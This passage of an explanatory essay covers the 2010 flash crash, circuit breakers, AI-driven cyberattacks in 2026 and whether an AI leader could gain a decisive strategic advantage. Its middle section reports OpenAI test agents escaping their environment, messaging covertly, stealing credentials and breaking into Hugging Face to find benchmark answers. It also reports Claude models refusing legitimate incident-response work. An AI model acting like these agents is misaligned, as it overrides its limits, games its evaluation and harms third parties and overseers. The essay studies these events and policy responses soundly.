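Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders had not changed their behavior during the crash. Together with slower firms doing similar business, these traders never held more than about 6,000 contracts at once during those four days, less than a tenth of what the company was selling. The crash therefore did not require any trading program to malfunction. (An early version of this research fed into the official report, so the two are not independent.)

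Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it represents, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares, which brings the prices back together. Menkveld and Yueshen find signs that this trade had broken down, so the company could sell only to buyers in the E-mini market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the first stocks to show such a breakdown were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

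In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, as CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) reports. The government accused him of "spoofing", placing large orders and canceling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, three professors in California, think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. Their study, summarized in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, attributes the crash to the state of the market and the way the company carried out its sale.

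The official account seems the best supported, and the breakdown between markets is a likely reason why one large sale did so much damage. The exchange's software halted trading at 2:45:28 in response to the price and the orders, without identifying the cause. If the halt had depended on knowing the cause, it would have had to wait months for the official report, and experts would still have disagreed.

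### Setting the trigger

American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average (an index of 30 large companies) fell 22.6 percent in one day. The halts are pre-committed responses, and the exchanges have found it hard to choose a good trigger for them. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, describes how the exchanges have raised and lowered the trigger.

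Market-wide circuit breakers were first triggered on 27 October 1997, in what was a false alarm. Trading stopped for half an hour when the Dow had fallen 4.5 percent, then for the rest of the day when the loss reached about 7 percent. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.5 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the SEC's staff found little evidence that the market had been short of buyers. The exchanges later raised the first trigger to 10 percent.

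The threshold for halting trading was too high for the flash crash, in which the Dow fell about 9 percent. A slightly larger fall would not have stopped trading either, because the rules did not allow a first-level halt after 2:30 p.m., and the big sale began at 2:32.

The SEC approved a rule 35 days after the crash that paused trading in any S&P 500 company for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The exchanges later replaced this with moving price limits for each share, and the SEC banned the placeholder bids. Under newer market-wide rules, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13 percent before that time. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

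A false alarm matters less if the halt is short. The first-level halt lasted an hour under the rules of 1988, 30 minutes in 1997 and 15 minutes under the current rules. The E-mini's halt could be far more sensitive because it lasted only five seconds. It was set to begin when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than 6 points, or about half of 1 percent. Hour-long halts at that threshold would have interrupted trading too much.

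### The four halts of March 2020

The 7 percent rule had its first real test when the coronavirus pandemic reached the United States.

| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The stock exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time. On 16 March they did so one second after the market opened, before most large companies' shares had started trading. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then fluctuated less from second to second. The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, studied the same four halts and also judged circuit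 breakers effective.

Exchanges and trading firms have an interest in this verdict, and nobody can know how the same four days would have gone without halts. The Federal Reserve was also cutting interest rates and lending to support the markets, which could have calmed traders by itself. The index fell further after every halt, though it had recovered somewhat by the close on 18 March. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because a halt only gives people time to find buyers and check their information, and investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less in a pandemic. In 2010, most prices had been wrong for only a few minutes, so even a short halt could help them recover.

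### Gaps between markets

The futures exchange, CME, was not connected to the stock exchanges' automatic alerts in March 2020. Its staff listened in on a conference call and halted trading by hand when they heard that the stock market had stopped. This took about a minute each time, and traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. Options exchanges later canceled about 5,000 trades that had reached the public record after the halts began. The delays seem to have done little damage, but prices can move a long way in less than a minute. In the flash crash, the E-mini fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

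Halts can also leave investors without price information when markets use different triggers. On 24 August 2015 the E-mini reached its own limit, a fall of 5 percent, and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m., according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, a copy of an SEC report. Investors therefore lost one of their main guides to prices in the five minutes before shares opened. The E-mini also reached this limit overnight before three of the four halts in 2020. In October 2020 CME raised its overnight limit to 7 percent to match the stock market. It also arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares after a halt, to give investors a guide to prices.

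These gaps resemble the uncovered routes in the worm simulations, but they were easier to close because a few exchanges under two regulators could agree on new rules within months. Filtering out worms required internet providers worldwide to cooperate.

### When people know the trigger

If the trigger for closing a market is published, traders who expect a closure may hurry to sell before it, and their selling can bring it on. Economists call this the "magnet effect". In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed the market after a fall of 7 percent. China suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market twice. An advisory committee to the SEC cited evidence that selling there had intensified as prices neared the limit. Something similar may have happened in New York in 1997, when the Dow fell another 200 points in the 24 minutes between the two halts.

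The MWCB Working Group found no such effect in 2020. The S&P 500 fell just over 6 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent trigger, and about 12 percent on 16 March without reaching the 13 percent trigger. This is only a handful of days, but the result makes sense, because a trader who expects a 15-minute halt loses little by waiting. The group draws no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, which the market has never come close enough to test. That trigger closes the market for the day, so it gives sellers a much stronger reason to rush.

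A worm writer has more freedom than a trader because they can design the worm to evade the defense. A worm that changes its code with each copy has no fixed content for a filter to recognize. Moore and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, the filter would need a separate description for every infected machine and would work no better than a blacklist. At Slammer's speed, defenders would then have about 14 seconds to react instead of two minutes. Another worm could hide in normal traffic and spread too slowly to set off an alarm, and AI-run intrusions can adapt in similar ways. An automatic defense that blocks anything unusual might catch more of these worms, but it would also cut off more healthy machines, and an attacker could trigger it on purpose to disconnect them.

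## AI agents in cyberattacks in 2026 and the speed of defense

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. These agents tried thousands of approaches and shared what worked, while the Slammer worm repeated a single method of attack. But they were much slower than the worm. The break-in took days, which gave people time to intervene, and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

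The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had given them, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

### Timeline of the Hugging Face intrusion

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The times of day come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own account by the technology company noze.

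| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline; testing resumes two days later |
| 9 July, 02:28 | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
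| 11 July, 22:43 | The agents gain administrator rights across several groups of Hugging Face servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents take their last action, after Hugging Face cuts their network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident |
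| 21 July | OpenAI publicly confirms that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions over those four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), but the agents could replace a failed approach almost at once. A person who needed 30 seconds to understand each action would have fallen further behind as the attack went on.

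### Hugging Face's delays

The first two days of this activity took place mostly outside Hugging Face. The agents got into its production servers on Saturday, 11 July. Several of its security systems detected signs of the attack, but according to noze, the company did not prioritize the alerts highly enough or connect them while the attack was running. A system that uses a language model to sort security alerts eventually connected them. The agents held administrator rights across several groups of servers for 39 and a half hours before Hugging Face cut them off.

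Hugging Face took much less time to contain the agents than to notice them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If it meant Monday, it shut the agents out within about 14 hours of noticing them. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed it.

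Hugging Face reversed most of the agents' gains by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys). It found no tampering with its public models. But the agents had already downloaded four private code repositories and read five datasets of test solutions, and Hugging Face could not undo that.

### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI had far more warning. The team that saw the agents' improvised message board in late May did not stop them from using it. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not stop the tests permanently until after the alert of 19 July, 22 days later. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier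 response."

OpenAI did respond quickly once, on 5 July, the day after the agents overloaded an internal server. Its security team took the server offline that day, removed the credentials the agents had been using, and reported a flaw to the server software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They therefore repaired a server, but the larger problem was a group of agents that kept looking for ways out. The French made a similar mistake at Sedan in 1940, when General Flavigny got his tanks into position and then misjudged the enemy in front of them.

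OpenAI argues in its report that the safeguards already on its public products would have identified the agents' behavior as unsafe. The company had left them off to find out what the models could do without them. That was a sensible way to run the test, but it required better monitoring from outside the test than OpenAI had.

Finding out who was responsible took longest. Hugging Face knew only that an AI system had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.) On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them.

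This delay mattered because only OpenAI could switch the agents off. Hugging Face had shut them out by 13 July, but over the next six days agents in OpenAI's tests attacked OpenAI's own network. Sabin reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

The agents' speed mattered most at Hugging Face, where Willison calculates that they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator control in under 13 hours. Even 13 hours would have given an on-call engineer a chance to intervene. At OpenAI, almost all of the delay was organizational, since staff had seen the agents' message board and judged that the tests could continue. Most of this evidence comes from the two companies, although the security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings and the stolen credentials appear in both companies' records.

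### Investigating at the agents' speed

After the attack, Hugging Face's staff ran AI agents over the attackers' log to work out what the attacking agents had taken. They estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible, since one person spending 30 seconds on each action would need about 147 hours, or more than 18 working days, to read the whole log. Any stolen credential the investigators missed could have let an attacker back in, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials they recovered after decoding the agents' traffic.

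The AI analysis probably saved more time in cleanup than in containment, since Hugging Face describes running it on the complete log. The system that connected the alerts was more important for stopping the attack, but it worked only after the agents had been inside for a day or more.

Safety rules also slowed Hugging Face somewhat. It first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because investigating an attack involves the same commands and code as carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, which is an easy way to commit to a response in advance. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a program that gives security teams more freedom to use its models.

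### The head start from Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders more time. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors, and decided not to release it to the public. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

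The length of this head start depends on which event is counted as its end. On 9 June, less than ten weeks after the earliest possible April date, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so an attacker still had to get around them to use Fable's full abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, came out in July. In June, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. On that estimate, other developers would have reached its level around November.

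Suppose a software maker needs five weeks to confirm a flaw and write and test a fix, and its customers need another eight weeks to install it. A ten-week lead is long enough to publish the fix but not to get it onto most machines, while a seven-month lead is long enough for both. Organizations outside the program could benefit only from fixes that others published, and many would not have known they had reason to hurry.

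Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of software flaws in a single update. He also said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is some evidence that repairs were keeping ahead of attackers.

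But these are counts of published fixes. A fix protects a machine only once someone installs it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look for the flaw on other machines. To know how many flaws defenders repaired in time, we would need to know how many remain and which ones attackers found first, which attackers have good reason to keep secret. It is also unclear how much of the repair work to credit to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws but was less sure that it had become better in practice at finding them, which was the help defenders needed most.

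### What attackers did in the autumn

Three weeks after Horne's remarks, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how attackers combined software meant for authorized security tests with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

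*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks took services offline, while others gave attackers a foothold inside a network for later use. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

Horne's earlier remarks and the NCSC's report may describe different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Suppliers had been finding and fixing previously unknown flaws. The attackers used weaknesses that the NCSC called neither new nor novel, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The head start from Mythos Preview gave little protection against these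 attacks because it helped suppliers repair their software, but customers still had to look after their own networks.

The NCSC also found that nearly all the attacks it had seen would have been prevented by ordinary good practice, such as installing updates promptly, removing old accounts, and giving each account only the rights it needs. These measures take effect before an attack begins, so they work however fast the attacker is. The Hugging Face intrusion is a partial exception because its agents used several previously unknown flaws, which no customer could have patched. However, noze blames the worst of the damage on three ordinary configuration mistakes.

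The NCSC's finding is encouraging, but it applies only to attacks that someone noticed. The agents in these attacks were easy to detect, and the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. Victims are also less likely to report a quiet attack that good practice would not have stopped. And many organizations have known for decades what good practice requires but still do not follow it, usually because it competes with their other work.

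### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker usually loses very little if an agent crashes a machine, but if a defender's agent disconnects a hospital's patient records by mistake, people may be hurt and somebody has to answer for it. Defenders therefore keep a person in charge of decisions that attackers can leave to software.

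Attackers also need only one opening. Suppose an organization has 100 weaknesses and a 99 percent chance of closing each one in time. The chance that it closes all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Human attackers might never have found a weakness that stayed open, but AI agents can try all 100 with little effort.

Defenders have their own advantage once an attacker is inside, because a serious break-in usually takes many steps and catching one can be enough. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a one in five chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is about 89 percent. Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, which they rarely are, since a company that is careless about one weakness is often careless about others. Hugging Face's systems caught some of the steps, but the company took longer to recognize what they had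 caught.

A supplier can also repair a flaw for millions of customers with one update, while an attacker has to break into each one separately. OpenAI (2026) made a version of this argument in July when it confirmed its role, saying it wants AI to help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them "at machine speed". In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Both companies would profit from that, and the open models that let Hugging Face continue its investigation are the kind that attackers were using by the autumn. But Hugging Face had good reason to complain that safeguards had blocked its work while its attackers faced none.

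So far, the evidence from 2026 favors Chismon's view in the short run. Suppliers repaired flaws faster than ever, but attacks on old weaknesses still rose. The defenders' case is stronger for products such as phones and web browsers, which update themselves within days, than for factory machines that can't be restarted without halting production.

The time available to install fixes is also getting shorter. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise yet built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organizations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours, though many still install them once a month.

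## Could an AI leader pull away before rivals respond?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated seven-month lead in exploiting software flaws, but this did not come close to letting Anthropic or the United States dominate other countries. Some researchers think a lead of a few months could eventually make such dominance possible, if AI progress becomes so fast that each month brings what now takes years.

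Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as an actor's lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A cautious or decent leader might have this advantage and never use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the leader must also be able to keep its position indefinitely.

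An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI work around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

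### Why followers might keep up

On the optimistic view, no single developer can get far ahead. Many companies and countries contribute to progress, and each learns from the others through trade, publication and theft. A leader would have to produce more new ideas than everyone else combined, and if it came close, the others could form a coalition against it.

The past few years mostly fit this view. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several tests of mathematics and coding. R1 was also *open-weight*, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months.

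Followers have several ways to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point to diminishing returns from adding more chips and data, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to reach it. Followers can also train their models on the answers that a leader's model gives to paying customers (distillation), or steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop the most capable states. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated those companies already. A stolen model is less useful to a thief who lacks the chips to run it or the skill to improve it.

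But a lag of a few months is reassuring only while progress is fairly slow. A follower six months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but only one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. Kokotajlo later changed his mind about whether followers would stay six months behind as progress sped up.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's premise, shared by many optimists, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that even then, with no sudden jump, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

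Kokotajlo started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. By that reasoning, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered them. The equivalent lead shrinks to 3 years if progress runs 10 times faster, and to less than four months if it runs 100 times faster.

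Leads of this length are common in technology, so the argument depends on whether a company could keep one. Kokotajlo thought it could, because spying and leaking depend on people, who would not become 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors or a parent company could support it for years. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time.

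The historical comparison is weaker than it looks. German tanks sent back to 1910 would soon have needed fuel and parts that Europe could not easily supply. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology but still lost the war in Afghanistan.

Critics also doubted that a company could afford to keep its discoveries to itself. If AI were making the whole economy grow very fast, competitors that sold their technology would earn huge revenues and spend them on chips. A company funded only by investors could fall behind within a year or two. It might avoid this by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. A government could also use taxes from the growing economy to fund a secret project.

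Kokotajlo replied that countries would find it harder to form a coalition to pool AI research than to impose a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. This is true, but a coalition of many governments would probably be less able than one company to use that advantage against everyone else.

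Kokotajlo (2021) wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument "was wrong" because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months to find the same 300. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

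If both sides keep everything secret, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart, even as the distance between them grows with their speed. In practice, a leader gets much of its progress from published research that its rivals can also use, which shrinks the lead in time. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of accelerating progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

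In his original scenario, the leader's advantage shrank from a year to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the corrected pace, 10 to 100 times that of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and 5 years is far short of the 30 he thought necessary.

Kokotajlo still thought one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did around 30 percent of the important research itself, because less of its progress would then help its rivals. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company might take over its own government from within, a danger that Yoon's failed attempt in South Korea has already raised.

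### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the routine work of AI development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code at one point. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted in March 2025 that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers and doing a growing share of their research.

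It is hard to tell from these figures how much faster the research has become. If programming takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 70 percent as long, so it goes only about 1.4 times faster. Researchers must still choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and interpret the results. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to remove 90 percent of its time, including most of the waiting.

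The case for a much larger speedup rests on growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in major training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these make training more than ten times as effective every year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while its share is small, but once AI can replace human researchers, the total could grow at something like AI's rate. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress might then take less than ten years.

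The argument is strongest for mathematics and software, where AI can test ideas quickly. It is weaker for drugs and particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive. AI research is in between because its largest experiments use thousands of chips for months. If a leader had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of those researchers might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

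### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models a contest between two groups of countries, a leader and a follower. The model follows the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely they use it) and hardware (how many chips and data centers they have). The leader starts with an advantage in all three that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, in simplified form,

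growth of technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

growth of deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

growth of hardware gap = e × income gap + f × hardware gap.

The numbers d and f are always negative, and a is negative whenever followers catch up by copying. If a is −0.2, the technology gap would by itself halve every three and a half years. The other numbers counteract this narrowing because using AI widely teaches its developers how to improve it (b), better AI is easier to put to use (c), and a richer country can build more data centers (e). When the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the model slows the leader's deployment.

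The gap can keep growing in three ways. If a is positive, better AI directly speeds up the search for even better AI, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. If a is negative, the gap can still grow through deployment when b × c is larger than a × d. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, a × d is 0.04. The follower then catches up if b and c are both 0.1 (b × c = 0.01), but the leader pulls away if they are both 0.3 (b × c = 0.09). Third, the gap can grow through hardware. Higher income pays for more data centers, which allow wider use, and wider use improves the technology and raises income again.

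Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with varying inputs, each run covering 20 simulated years. In about half of the runs, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer than the follower. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made a hundredfold gap more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with such a gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a two-year one.

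Sytsma then tested whether two policy responses could still work after the leader was five times richer than the follower. The stronger one, "full-stack denial", limits the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

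| Response begun at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion (1,942 runs) | Without one (82 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial that began well before the fivefold gap worked about a quarter of the time. When it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average.

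These percentages are shares of sampled assumptions, and Sytsma warns against reading them as forecasts. The choice of ranges largely determines how often an intelligence explosion appears. The number a was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight started with a positive value. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter would have started with one.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain while the rest spreads to others. If the leader kept only 5 percent, the limit would be about 0.1. No one has measured any of these values for an AI that can do all of its own research, because no such AI exists yet.

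The model also leaves out alliances, which weaker states have usually used to check a stronger one. When Sytsma's responses begin, five countries that each have a fifth of the leader's income could together match it. If the leader's income were a hundred times each country's, it would take a hundred of them. An alliance formed early could therefore do far more than the model allows, but coalitions in earlier centuries were slow, which is a reason not to count on one.

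"Denial" is hard for a follower to use. The United States has led in AI and has restricted China's access to chips, so the restrictions have protected the leader. A follower can use such restrictions only if it supplies something that the leader cannot quickly replace, such as the rare earth metals that China refines. But even the runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, which is long enough for governments to act if they recognize early what is happening.

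### Would rivals notice in time?

Rivals could find it difficult to recognize an AI leader's advance if the strongest models stay inside the companies that build them. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research argue that companies have a growing reason to keep them there. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so an AI that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market. Keeping it secret also prevents rivals from learning from its answers.

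Suppose a company's released products are six months ahead of its nearest competitor's, and it has been using a better model internally for four months. Its true lead is closer to ten months, but its competitors will measure the gap from the released products, so their response will start four months late. The internal model may also have been speeding up the company's research meanwhile.

The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, but so far they have often talked about them. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. A company that wants investors, staff and government contracts has reason to advertise its progress. It would have less reason to do so if it believed it was close to a decisive lead.

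Secrecy is also less complete than it seems. A company would need to buy a great many chips and enough electricity to run them, and satellites can photograph its data centers. If Kokotajlo's contacts are right about Chinese espionage, the Chinese government may learn about an American company's progress before most of the American government does. But satellite photos can't show whether the company is using its chips to serve customers or to design its next model.

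Even people with full access can misjudge what they see, as OpenAI's staff did for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would have to interpret much thinner evidence about a project whose own staff might not understand how fast it was improving.

Stix and colleagues want companies to describe their most capable systems to selected government agencies before using them internally. Laws that require some reporting from developers are a step in this direction. Kokotajlo and several co-authors go further in *AI 2040*, a proposal he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. They want the United States and China to be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither races out of fear of what the other is hiding. Each side would then notice a sudden advance much sooner, but could also copy the other's discoveries more easily, which the leading country may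 not accept.

### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, rivals would sabotage its project before it could pull away, and that because every country knows this, none should try. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

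A state could begin the sabotage covertly, using spies to learn about the project and then insiders or hackers to damage the training process so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data center's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects would be very hard to protect. Building a data center underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and an enemy could interfere during construction. They think this form of deterrence exists by default, without any treaty.

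The proposal is attractive on timing because a threat that works requires no response. It resembles a pre-committed response, but it has no exact threshold. A stock exchange halts trading at a fall of exactly 7 percent, and South Korea's parliament needed exactly 151 votes. No similar line separates a "destabilizing" AI project from an ordinary one, because the same data center can serve customers and train a more powerful model on the same day.

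Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest inspections in which an AI system examines a project's code and reports only whether the project breaks an agreed limit, so that human inspectors learn no secrets. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting system. They also want governments to agree in advance on which acts belong to which step of escalation, and to build large data centers far from cities.

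Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise another difficulty with detection. Better algorithms and chips steadily shrink the data center a given model requires, and developers are learning to spread training across several sites, so there may eventually be no single large target to watch or attack. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently.

Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. But a company that blames its failure on a software bug hasn't learned that its rival will stop it, so it will probably try again. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to let the victim know about the sabotage, which raises the danger of retaliation.

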